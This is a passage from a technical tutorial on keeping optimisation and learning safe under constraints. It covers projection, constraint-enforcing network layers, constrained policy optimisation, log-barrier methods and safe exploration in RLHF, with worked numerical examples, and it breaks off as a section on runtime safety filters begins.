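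This constraint limits the average score, so individual responses can still exceed the limit. Suppose negative scores mean harmless, the limit is zero, and 99 responses score −1 while one dangerous response scores 50. The average is −0.49, which meets the limit. If the model made the 99 harmless responses more cautious, the dangerous one could score even higher without breaking the limit.

Giving every unsafe response a cost of 1 and every safe one a cost of 0 prevents this offsetting, because the average cost is then the share of responses that are unsafe. A limit of 0.001 on that share still allows a model that writes a million responses a day to produce about 1,000 unsafe ones.

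Constraining every response means setting the limit on the share of unsafe responses to zero, and then the multiplier can never fall, because the share can't be negative. Training may also be unable to meet that limit, because a language model usually samples each word from a distribution that gives every word some probability. Every possible response, including the unsafe ones, therefore has some chance of appearing. Training can make the chance of an unsafe response very small, but ruling it out requires restricting what the model can output.

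## Projecting each step back onto the safe set

Projected gradient descent corrects each step before it becomes the next iterate, whereas a Lagrangian method reacts to a violation after it happens. A. A. Goldstein published the projection method in 1964, and E. S. Levitin and Boris Polyak published it in 1966.

### Projected gradient descent

Each round has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step from x to z = x − α·∇f(x), where α is the step size and ∇f(x) is the slope of the objective.
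2. Replace x with the safe point nearest to z.

In the small problem, which minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the slope is 2(x − 2) and the safe point nearest to z is the smaller of z and 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 0, the first three iterates are 0.4, 0.72 and 0.976. The next gradient step reaches about 1.18, and projection moves it back to 1. Every later gradient step goes to 1.2 and is projected back to 1, so the solver stays at the solution, without using a penalty coefficient or a multiplier.

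Every iterate is safe because each round ends with a projection. A solver that runs out of time after two rounds returns 0.72, which is within the limit but isn't the best answer. The intermediate point z can be unsafe, so if x is the pressure in a real boiler, the operator must calculate z without applying it and try only the projected value. Measuring the slope at x = 1 by testing a slightly higher pressure would also break the limit.

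The method is certain to approach the best safe value if the objective and the feasible set are convex, the objective's slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and α is at most 1/L. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. After k steps, the objective is at most D²/(2αk) above the best safe value, where D is the distance from the start to the solution. In the small problem, L = 2 and D = 1, so the bound after three steps is 1.67. The bound holds for every problem that meets these conditions, and the true gap here is much smaller, at 0.049.

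If the objective isn't convex, the iterates are still safe and the objective still never rises, but the method may settle at any stationary point, meaning a point that a gradient step followed by a projection leaves unchanged. In the earlier cosine problem, which minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, the feasible set is the interval from 0 to π/6. With a step size of 0.25 and a start at 0.1, the solver reaches the correct answer, π/6, in eight steps, although no weighted-sum penalty can find it. If it starts at exactly 0, which is the worst safe point, it never moves because the slope there is zero.

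### What a projection costs

For simple sets, a formula gives the safe point nearest to z. In the table, a·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

| Safe set | Nearest safe point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Box: each coordinate between l and u | min(u, max(l, z)) in each coordinate | Limits 0 and 1: (1.5, −0.2) becomes (1, 0) |
| Half-space: a·x ≤ b | z − a·max(0, a·z − b)/‖a‖² | y ≤ x: (3, 5) becomes (4, 4) |
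| Ball of radius r around c | c + r(z − c)/‖z − c‖ if z is outside | Radius 1 around the origin: (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) |

These formulas need only a few operations per coordinate. The half-space example comes from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), which points out that no such formula exists in general for several half-spaces at once. A solver then has to find the nearest point numerically, and in a neural network it has to do this for every training example. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose solver for this search on problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. Training took about 14 hours for only 12 passes over the data.

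Other methods keep every iterate safe without projecting. The Frank–Wolfe method, from 1956, replaces the objective with its tangent at x, finds the safe point s where the tangent is lowest, and moves part of the way from x to s. If the safe set is convex, every point between them is safe. Finding s can take much less computation than finding the nearest safe point. To divide a budget among 1,000 projects, for example, the solver only has to find the project with the lowest slope, because s gives that project the whole budget.

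A designer can also reparameterise the problem, which means rewriting it in terms of a new variable whose every value is safe. With x = 1 − eʷ, any number w gives an x below 1, so ordinary gradient descent on w never breaks the limit. But the solution x = 1 corresponds to w = −∞. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent is still about 0.02 short of the limit after 100 steps. Neural networks often contain such reparameterisations. A sigmoid function keeps an output between two bounds, and a softmax produces positive numbers that add up to 1.

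Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing feasibility directly in one of these ways whenever the structure of the feasible set allows it to be done with little computation. They add that large neural networks usually lack such a structure.

### How projection fails

Projection needs an exact description of the safe set. If the objective improves towards the edge, the solver ends exactly on the edge, so a limit set even slightly too high leads to a violation. For example, if the boiler's shell bursts above 0.95 rather than 1, projection onto x ≤ 1 still returns 1, which is unsafe. The designer can move the limit inwards by a margin, but has to know how large the error might be. Some requirements have no formula. Nobody can write down the set of all safe responses a language model might give, or compute the one nearest to an unsafe draft.

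A point outside a non-convex set can have several nearest points in the set. Suppose x is unsafe between −1 and 1, as when a robot has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other. Projection moves 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1, so a tiny change in the step can send the solver to the opposite side. The solver can also get stuck at a poor solution. If the objective is (x − 2)² and the solver is at −1, a gradient step of size 0.1 takes it to −0.4, and projection returns it to −1. The objective is 9 there but 0 at the safe point x = 2. A step size above 1/6 would take the solver past 0, and it would end up on the same side as x = 2.

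An inexact solver causes a smaller but more common failure. If it computes the nearest point to within 0.001, the returned point may be up to 0.001 outside the set. Tightening the limit by the solver's tolerance fixes this, as long as the solver's error stays within that tolerance.

When there are several constraints, projecting onto each in turn can still leave a point that violates one of them. For example, suppose the point is (1, 1) and the constraints are y ≤ 0 and y ≥ x. Projecting onto the first gives (1, 0). Projecting that onto the second gives (0.5, 0.5), which breaks the first constraint again. Each further round halves the violation, so after ten rounds it is about 0.001, and the points approach the nearest safe point, (0, 0). For convex sets that overlap, repeated rounds generally lead to a safe point, though not always the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm adds a correction to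 each projection so that the points converge to the nearest one. Stopping either method early can leave a violation, and a programmer who checks only the last constraint won't notice it.

### Network layers that enforce constraints

A designer can build projection into a neural network as its last layer. Training then adjusts the network's weights freely, and the layer moves each output into the safe set. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes this as a reparameterisation. It distinguishes safe sets that are the same for every input, such as the limits of a motor, from those that change with the input, such as a robot's safe movements, which depend on where the obstacles are.

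HardNet handles several linear constraints at once with a single formula. If y is the network's raw output and the constraints are Ay ≤ b, with one row of the matrix A per constraint, the layer returns

y′ = y − A⁺·max(0, Ay − b), where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, Ay′ = Ay − max(0, Ay − b). Each entry of Ay′ is the smaller of the corresponding entries of Ay and b, so y′ meets every constraint. For the point (1, 1) above, the formula gives (0, 0) in one step. It corrects the broken constraint y ≤ 0 by moving the point parallel to the edge of the other constraint, so it doesn't break that one.

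The result isn't always the nearest safe point. The formula moves (−1, 1) to (−2, 0), although (−1, 0) is nearer. Min and Azizan prove that if the plain network can approximate any continuous function, the network with the layer can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

In their first experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks to learn a curve that had to avoid certain regions between −2 and 2. All 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2. One network had a quadratic penalty on violations at the training points, and another used DC3, an earlier method that corrects each output with a series of gradient steps. The table shows averages over five runs.

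| Network | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Time to compute outputs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.14 ms | 2.2 s |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 ms | 3.9 s |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 6.02 ms | 15.7 s |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.88 ms | 5.6 s |

The penalty didn't help because it acted only at the training points, while the layer acts on every input. HardNet was also the most accurate, because the constraints gave it information about the curve where it had no data. Less informative constraints would presumably improve accuracy less.

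The second experiment used a family of non-convex optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. HardNet met all the constraints and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's objective value, taking 6.7 milliseconds compared with the solver's 1,182. Training HardNet took 1,344 seconds, about 17 times as long as training a network with a penalty. The penalised network met the inequalities but slightly violated every equality.

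A layer that enforces constraints can also hinder learning. Suppose the limit is 1, the correct output for some input is 0.5, and the raw output is 3. The layer returns 1, and would still do so if the raw output fell slightly, so the error doesn't change and the network learns nothing from this example. *Soft-Radial Projection* notes that researchers understand less about convergence to the true solution when the layer changes the raw output substantially. Designers still usually train with the layer in place. Grontas and colleagues warn that adding it only afterwards can make training unstable or the results worse.

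### Redundant, numerous and curved constraints

HardNet's formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. Suppose a designer limits a single output to x ≤ 1 and, redundantly, to x ≤ 2. The matrix AAᵀ then has no inverse. With the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, the layer averages the two corrections and moves x = 3 to 1.5, which breaks the stricter limit. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same failure in two dimensions.

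Zhao and colleagues' layer computes a candidate output for each small group of constraints, discards the unsafe candidates and picks the remaining one closest to the raw output. At least one candidate is always safe if the safe set isn't empty, so the layer works with any number of linear constraints. However, the number of groups can grow quickly with the number of output coordinates. With 20 constraints, there are 210 groups for an output with two coordinates and more than a million for one with 20. Zhao and colleagues report no violations and a mean squared error 73% below that of a network with a penalty.

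Equality constraints are easier to handle by projection. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) includes a model of a distillation column with nine outputs and four linear balance equations, which an analytic projection satisfies exactly without an iterative solver.

Πnet computes the true nearest point for any convex set by splitting the set into two simpler ones. One contains the points that satisfy a system of linear equations, and the other is, for instance, a box. Its projection layer alternates between them using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which converges to the nearest point if some point satisfies the constraints strictly. In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, and its output then satisfies the equalities exactly but the inequalities only approximately. On the vast majority of test problems, Πnet's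 solution violated the constraints by at most 0.001 and had an objective within 5% of the best, which Grontas and colleagues counted as optimal.

They also used Πnet to plan the movements of a fleet of vehicles. The layer enforced limits on each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. It didn't enforce collision avoidance, because that constraint isn't convex, so a plan can satisfy every constraint the layer enforces and still have vehicles collide.

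*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints by replacing each one with its tangent, applying a damped version of the HardNet step, and repeating. The damping lets the point cross the edges of constraints it already satisfies. Without it, the steps can stall outside the safe set. Under regularity conditions, the squared violation shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so it tends to zero but need not reach it.

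They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to plan ten steps around an obstacle. Each plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer ran 500 iterations per plan. The table compares the layer's plans with those of a conventional solver from 100 starting positions.

| Method | Average excess cost | Largest error in the motion equations | Largest breach of control limits | Largest breach of the obstacle constraint |
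|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Penalty | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.109 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ has the lowest cost and the smallest inequality violations, but none of its columns is zero. The error in the motion equations matters most because the robot would not exactly reach the planned positions, so it may hit an obstacle that the plan narrowly clears.

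### Constrained policy optimisation

An agent that learns by trial and error has to run each policy to collect data, so every iterate should be safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that aims to keep the expected total cost within a limit at every iterate. Each update looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit and lie in the trust region, which is the set of policies within a KL divergence of δ from the current one.

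Nobody knows the cost of a new policy before running it, so CPO, the resulting algorithm, estimates it from data that the current policy has collected. It takes the current policy's cost and adds the effect of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. This ignores that different actions lead to different states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such an estimate matches the true cost in both value and slope at the current policy, but can be wrong further away.

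Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If the limit is d, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected total cost in any state. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the excess is at most 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so a bound of 140 provides no useful guarantee.

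An exact version of the update subtracts enough from the cost limit to cover the worst possible error, so every policy meets the limit if the first one does. Achiam and colleagues don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

The practical algorithm adds two more approximations. The first replaces the constraint with its tangent at the current point. If the constraint is x² ≤ 1 and the current point is 0.5, the tangent allows any x up to 1.25, where x² is 1.56. From 0.95, it allows x up to 1.0013, where x² is 1.003. Small steps near the edge can therefore still violate the constraint, but only slightly.

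Second, the algorithm estimates costs and slopes from a limited number of runs. Suppose the limit is 10, and the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20. The average over 100 runs then has a standard error of 2, so a policy with a true cost of 12 appears to meet the limit about 16% of the time. CPO checks each proposed update before accepting it, but the check uses the same sampled estimates.

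When a policy breaks the limit so badly that no nearby policy meets it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues also add the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In simulated tasks, where robots had either to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone or to collect apples while avoiding bombs, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A Lagrangian baseline usually met the limit in the end but sometimes exceeded it during training. With a fixed penalty, a four-legged robot incurred huge costs at a coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn rewards at a coefficient of 5. However, simple Lagrangian methods did better than CPO in the later Safety Gym tests.

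Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduce PCPO, which handles reward and safety in separate steps. It first improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. The agent never runs the resulting intermediate policy, so it does no harm if that policy exceeds the cost limit. PCPO then projects this policy onto the set of policies that meet the limit, measuring distance either between the network's weights or by KL divergence. *CSPO* (2026) describes this as simpler than CPO's joint problem, with the drawback that it enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

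However, PCPO projects onto the same linear approximation of the constraint that CPO uses, estimated from the same kind of samples. Its violation bound is identical to CPO's when the current policy meets the limit, and weakens the further the policy exceeds it. The proof of convergence also assumes a convex constraint set, which neural network policies rarely have. For several constraints, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each in turn, which can leave an earlier constraint violated unless the cycle is repeated enough times.

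Across four simulated tasks, PCPO still violated constraints, but on average it had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Two of the tasks were robot tasks from the CPO paper, and the other two concerned fairness in traffic management.

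## Staying inside the safe set with a logarithmic barrier

Projection often leaves the solver exactly on the edge of the safe set, where any error in the safety limit becomes a violation. A barrier method stops a little short of the edge because it adds a term to the objective being minimised, and that term grows without bound as the remaining margin shrinks. Ragnar Frisch proposed the logarithmic barrier in 1955, and Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed it into a general method in the 1960s. Such methods are called interior-point methods.

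### Shrinking the barrier in stages

With m constraints, g₁(x) ≤ 0 to gₘ(x) ≤ 0, the method minimises the total

f(x) − μ·[log(−g₁(x)) + … + log(−gₘ(x))].

Each −gᵢ(x) is the margin left on one constraint. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start at a point that satisfies every constraint with some margin.
2. Minimise the total for the current μ, starting from the current point.
3. Stop if μ is small enough. Otherwise divide it by a fixed factor, such as 10, and return to step 2.

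The small problem minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. If s is the margin 1 − x, the objective plus the barrier term is (1 + s)² − μ·log s, and its slope is zero when 2s(1 + s) = μ.

| μ | Minimiser x | Margin s | Objective above the optimum | μ/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.00998 | 2.01 |

The minimisers approach x = 1 from the safe side, whereas those of a quadratic penalty approach it from the unsafe side.

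For a convex problem, the objective at the exact minimiser x is at most mμ above the best safe value f*. The slope of the total is zero at x, so x also minimises the Lagrangian f(x) + Σλᵢgᵢ(x) with λᵢ = μ/(−gᵢ(x)). Each product λᵢgᵢ(x) equals −μ, so the Lagrangian at x is f(x) − mμ. At the best safe point, no gᵢ is positive, so the Lagrangian is at most f* and therefore f(x) − mμ ≤ f*. In the small problem, m is 1 and the excess is μ − s², just below the bound. The last column of the table gives the multiplier estimate, which approaches the true value of 2.

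The bound lets a designer choose the final μ in advance. With 100 convex constraints and a tolerance of 0.001, μ must fall to 0.00001. A solver that stops before it reaches the minimiser adds further error.

### Newton's method and self-concordance

A small μ makes the total hard to minimise by gradient descent. In the small problem, its curvature at the minimiser is 2 + μ/s², which is about 46 for μ = 0.1 and about 406 for μ = 0.01. The largest stable step size therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to μ.

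Newton's method approximates the objective plus the barrier by a parabola and steps towards the parabola's lowest point, dividing the slope by the curvature to find the step. This works well as long as the curvature changes little over the step. The barrier term −log s, where s is the margin, has curvature 1/s², so shrinking the margin by 10% raises the curvature by 23%, whether the margin was 0.1 or 0.00001. A convex function is self-concordant if its curvature is limited in how fast it can change relative to its size. In one dimension, the absolute value of the third derivative must be at most twice the second derivative to the power 3/2, and −log s meets this limit exactly.

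Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski showed in the late 1980s that, under this condition, the number of Newton steps needed to cut the error by a fixed factor in linear and convex quadratic problems grows at most in proportion to √m. The number also doesn't depend on the units of the variables. Each step requires solving a system of linear equations, which is too slow for a neural network with millions of weights. The method also requires formulas for the constraints. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour point out in *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) that nobody can construct a self-concordant barrier for unknown constraints.

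### A step can jump over the edge

The barrier rises to infinity at the edge of the safe set, but a solver moves in discrete steps and can land outside it. On the small problem with μ = 0.1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 starts at x = 0 and moves to 0.975, 0.488 and then 1.195, which is unsafe.

A program that computes only slopes may not detect that an iterate has crossed the limit at x = 1. The slope of the barrier term, μ/(1 − x), is negative when x is above 1, so the barrier pushes the iterates away from the safe set. They settle at about 2.05, beyond the unconstrained optimum of 2. A program that evaluates the logarithm gets an error or an undefined value, which at least shows that something has gone wrong.

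Newton's method can overshoot too. Suppose the solver has found the minimiser for μ = 0.1, at x = 0.952, and then reduces μ to 0.01. The next full Newton step overshoots to x = 1.25. The usual remedy is a backtracking line search, which halves the step until the new point is strictly safe and the total has fallen enough. Here the solver halves the first step three times and the second once, and after five steps the margin is within a millionth of its correct value.

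A line search tries unsafe points and rejects them. If each trial is a run of a real machine, the solver must instead limit its step before moving. Suppose the constraint function changes by at most L per unit of distance. A solver with margin s can then move s/(2L) in any direction and keep at least half its margin. Usmanova and colleagues adopt this rule from earlier work by Oliver Hinder and Yinyu Ye. In the small problem L is 1, so the iterates from x = 0 are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on.

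The cap keeps these iterates safe, but with a step size of 0.25 and μ = 0.1, they keep bouncing around 0.952 instead of settling. The full rule therefore also limits the step size to the reciprocal of a bound on the total's local curvature, so that each step lowers the total.

### Solvers that allow unsafe iterates

Many interior-point solvers are not designed to keep their iterates safe. They introduce a slack variable s, replace g(x) ≤ 0 with the equation g(x) + s = 0, and apply the barrier only to s. The slack stays positive throughout, but the equation only has to hold at the end. In the small problem, such a solver can start from x = 3 and s = 1, where x − 1 + s is 3 instead of 0. If the next step removes 90% of this error and leaves s at 0.1, then x is 1.2, which still violates x ≤ 1.

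This arrangement saves the user from finding a safe starting point, and the widely used solver IPOPT works this way. Its answer may be just as good, but a solver called "interior-point" does not necessarily keep its iterates inside the safe set. If a solver stops early, the user should check how much the returned point violates the constraints.

A user without a safe starting point can look for one in a preliminary phase, by minimising t subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ t for every constraint. This phase can start from any x if the initial t is large enough, and can stop as soon as t is negative. Its iterates can be unsafe, so the phase doesn't help when each iterate is a trial on a real machine.

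### Equalities and safe sets with no interior

The preliminary phase fails if no point satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. For x² ≤ 0, the lowest possible t is zero, so the logarithm of the margin is undefined even at x = 0, the only safe point. Writing an equality h(x) = 0 as the two inequalities h(x) ≤ 0 and −h(x) ≤ 0 causes the same failure, because both margins can't be positive at once.

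Solvers therefore handle equalities separately. They can apply the barrier only to the inequalities and restrict each Newton step to satisfy the linearised equalities. If the equalities are linear and the starting point satisfies them, so does every iterate. A step can violate a curved equality, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. Moving 0.1 along the tangent from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), where x² + y² is 1.01, and later steps have to correct the error. Sometimes the designer can also eliminate a variable, for example by replacing y with 1 − x if the two must add up to 1.

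Loosening the equality to a narrow band, such as −0.001 ≤ h(x) ≤ 0.001, creates an interior, but it changes the requirement and can make a gradient method very slow. The margin inside the band is never above 0.001, so if h changes by 1 per unit of distance, the safe-step rule allows moves across the band of at most 0.0005. The rule limits step length in every direction, so it also slows moves along the band.

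### Constraints known only from noisy measurements

An operator tuning a machine may be able to measure how close each setting comes to a temperature limit without having a formula for the temperature. Projection is then impossible, but a barrier method needs only the current margin and the slopes of the objective and the constraint. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents LB-SGD for this case. The method applies gradient descent to the log barrier and chooses each step size from measurements.

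Its step limit uses the curvature of the constraint instead of the overall bound L. Let θ be the slope of the constraint function in the direction of the step, and suppose that this slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. A solver with margin s may then move at most

s / (2|θ| + √(sM)),

and keeps at least half its margin. For the constraint x² − 1 ≤ 0 at x = 0, the margin is 1, the slope is 0 and M is 2, so the solver may move 0.71. The older rule has to use the steepest slope anywhere in the safe set, L = 2, and allows only 0.25. Near the edge the two rules differ little. At x = 0.9 the limits are 0.045 and 0.048.

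With noisy measurements, LB-SGD averages several readings at each point, then computes the step from pessimistic estimates of the margin and the slope. If it can measure only values, it estimates slopes by testing nearby points that are close enough to be safe as well.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user knows a starting point that satisfies every constraint with some margin.
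- The objective and the constraints are smooth, and the user knows upper bounds on their slopes and on M.
- The safe set is bounded.
- The noise in the values averages out to zero, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution whose spread the user knows.
- At every point near the edge, some direction increases all the small margins at once, at no less than a fixed rate.

Under these assumptions, every tested point is safe with a probability the user chooses. The method divides the permitted failure probability among all the constraints and steps. For one constraint, 1,000 steps and an overall risk of 1%, each estimate may fail with a probability of 0.001%. Reducing the failure probability of each estimate from 1% to 0.001% raises the allowance for noise only from 2.1 to 3.4 times the noise level.

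The bound on M matters most in practice, since nobody can check it everywhere before starting. If the constraint in the example above is really 4x² − 1 ≤ 0, M is 8. A user who assumes M is 2 would allow a move of 0.71 from x = 0, which raises the constraint function to +1 and violates the constraint. The user could not detect the error from measurements at x = 0, because both constraints have the same margin and slope there.

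A method that is too cautious can stall, because the permitted step falls to zero when the pessimistic estimate of the margin does. Usmanova and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the measurements are precise enough, because the barrier keeps every margin above a fixed multiple of μ. But this guaranteed multiple shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, it is about 0.04 for one constraint and 0.00002 for three, though actual margins may be much larger.

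### The price in measurements

Staying safe near the edge of the safe set requires many measurements. The slope of the barrier is proportional to μ/s, so an error of e in the margin s changes the slope by about μe/s². Close to the solution, s is of the same order as μ, so the change is about e/μ. To keep this change below μ, the method must measure the margin to within about μ². Averaging n readings reduces the error only by a factor of √n, so each step needs a number of readings proportional to 1/μ⁴.

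Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of readings needed for a final accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε⁶ for convex problems and 1/ε⁷ for non-convex ones. Halving the error therefore takes 64 or 128 times as many readings. If only values are available, the total also grows with the square of the number of variables. Usmanova and colleagues compare this with the best practical convex method for known constraints, which needs about 1/ε³, and attribute the difference to the safety requirement.

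The main alternative is safe Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the objective and constraints from all the measurements so far and tests only points that the model predicts to be safe. SafeOpt, the standard version, looks for the global optimum, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. LineBO reduces the time by searching along one line at a time. Usmanova and colleagues compared both with the barrier method on small test problems whose solutions lie on the edge of the safe set. The table shows average running times in seconds, using a faster variant of SafeOpt for the problems with three and four variables.

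| Problem | Variables | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective, linear constraints | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic objective, linear constraints | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Bell-shaped objective, quadratic constraint | 10 | not run | 298 | 2.2 |
| Bell-shaped objective, quadratic constraint | 20 | not run | 1,038 | 2.7 |

With four variables, LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than either alternative on the quadratic problem, but it only matched LineBO on a non-convex test problem. LineBO can get stuck on the edge of the safe set because few of the lines it tries lead to better safe points, but it had no such difficulty when the solution was well inside the set. For a problem with two or three variables and expensive measurements, a global search may be worth the computing time.

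### Safe iterates and a poor answer

For non-convex problems, LB-SGD guarantees only an approximate KKT point, which need not be a good solution. Such a point is safe, and for some non-negative multipliers, the gradient of the Lagrangian is nearly zero and so is each multiplier times its constraint's margin.

The earlier cosine problem is an example. It minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x from 0 to π/2, and its solution is π/6, or about 0.524. Suppose the solver applies a barrier with μ = 0.01 to the first constraint and uses projection to keep x from falling below 0. The slope of the total is

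−sin x + 0.01·cos x/(0.5 − sin x).

At x = 0.01 the objective's slope is −0.01 and the barrier's is +0.02, so descent with small steps moves x back to 0, the worst safe point. The two slopes cancel at about x = 0.021, and from any safe start above that point the solver reaches 0.503, close to the solution. Every iterate is safe in both cases, so you couldn't detect the bad result from a record of constraint violations.

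Projected gradient descent gets stuck on this problem only if it starts at exactly 0, but with the barrier, descent gets stuck from other starting points too. Starting with a large μ makes this worse. With μ = 0.1, the barrier's slope outweighs the objective's everywhere, so descent from any safe point ends at 0. Reducing μ afterwards doesn't help, because at x = 0 the total still rises with x for every positive μ. Running the solver from several safe points, starting with a small μ, would find the better solution.

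The convex bound also fails here. At 0.503, the objective is 0.01025 above its best safe value, slightly more than the bound of mμ = 0.01.

### Training policies with a barrier

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019), the first well-known barrier method for reinforcement learning, does not guarantee that every iterate satisfies the constraint. It adds a log barrier on the expected cost to the objective of PPO, a standard training algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. The barrier's coefficient is 1/t, so a larger t weakens the barrier. IPO uses an ordinary learning rate, so a single update can move the policy past the cost limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

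Liu and colleagues also state that their objective is within m/t of the constrained optimum. Their proof assumes that any policy where the slope is zero minimises the Lagrangian. This is true of convex problems but not of neural networks in general, as the cosine problem shows. The bound also applies to PPO's approximate objective, not to the reward.

The method is simple, however, and over ten runs on each of three simulated robot tasks, it earned more reward at lower cost than CPO. A Lagrangian method sometimes found equally good policies, but its results varied more during training. Raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed convergence. According to *CSPO*, a larger t makes the slopes near the edge steeper.

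LB-SGD adds the missing step rule. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that, with high probability, every policy LB-SGD tries during training meets the limits. Under further conditions on the policy class, the final policy is also close to the global optimum, up to an error that depends on how well the class can represent good policies. These conditions exclude traps like the one in the cosine problem. The table gives some of their comparisons, where ε is the target accuracy.

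| Method | What meets the cost limits | Samples needed | Simulator that can start anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | The average over training, to within ε | 1/ε² | Needed |
| C-NPG-PDA | The average over training | 1/ε⁴ | Not needed |
| RPG-PD | The final policy | 1/ε¹⁴ | Needed |
| LB-SGD | Every policy, with high probability | 1/ε⁶ | Not needed |

The methods assume different kinds of policy, so their exponents are only roughly comparable. Between C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD, which make similar assumptions, safety at every iterate adds a factor of 1/ε².

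Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on the three Safety Gym robots, using a policy with about 588,400 parameters and a learned model of the robot's world. They first trained each agent to reach a large goal area, then switched to a smaller one. After the switch, an augmented Lagrangian method had to learn a new multiplier, and its costs rose rapidly. LB-SGD kept the costs within the limit but received slightly less reward. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because errors in the learned model bias the cost estimates.

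### Learning from human judgements

A method that estimates slopes by testing altered policies has to keep those policies safe too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for language models with a method called ZO-LBPG. It doesn't train a separate model to predict people's preferences, and learns only from yes-or-no judgements:

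1. The current policy produces responses, and evaluators judge whether each is acceptable. The share of positive answers gives an estimate of the safety margin, which the method lowers to allow for error.
2. The method alters the policy slightly in many random directions and produces a second response for each, with the same random seed. Evaluators judge which response in each pair is more helpful and which is safer, and their answers give the slopes.
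3. The method takes a barrier step, short enough to keep at least half of each margin.

Sharing the seed makes the two responses identical until the policies first produce different words, which removes much of the random variation between the responses. With high probability, every policy in training, including the altered ones, meets the limits.

In a synthetic test with six states and three constraints, none of ZO-LBPG's policies violated a constraint in ten runs, while about two thirds of the policies from a Lagrangian-type method did. The Lagrangian-type method came closer to the best reward, however. In a second test, on a language model with three billion parameters, ZO-LBPG kept its estimated margin positive in all three runs and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin.

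The language-model test was possible only because Chen and colleagues trained just eight parameters and simulated the evaluators. At their batch sizes, 300 training steps took well over 100 million simulated judgements. In theory, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, where d is the number of trained parameters. They emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on d, but if the constants are similar, that term dominates only when ε is below 1/d⁵ (about 0.00003 for d = 8).

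All these training methods limit an expected cost or an average harm score, so their guarantees belong to the lowest of the three levels that Brunke and colleagues describe. A limit of zero would be stricter, but if costs are never negative, the margin is never positive, so a barrier method has no valid starting point. Control barrier functions restrict an agent's actions while it runs and, despite their name, add no logarithmic term to the objective.

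## Filtering an agent's actions while it runs

A limit on expected cost guarantees little about the next action a robot takes. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and, if necessary, replaces it with a safe one before the robot carries it out. The safety guarantee depends on how the filter decides which actions are safe, not on what the agent proposes, so it can hold even if the agent is badly trained or still learning.

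### Which actions to allow

The simplest filter predicts the next state and blocks any action that leads straight to failure. This is too weak because an action can avoid immediate failure but make later failure unavoidable. For example, a car 39 metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but it may already be going too fast to stop.

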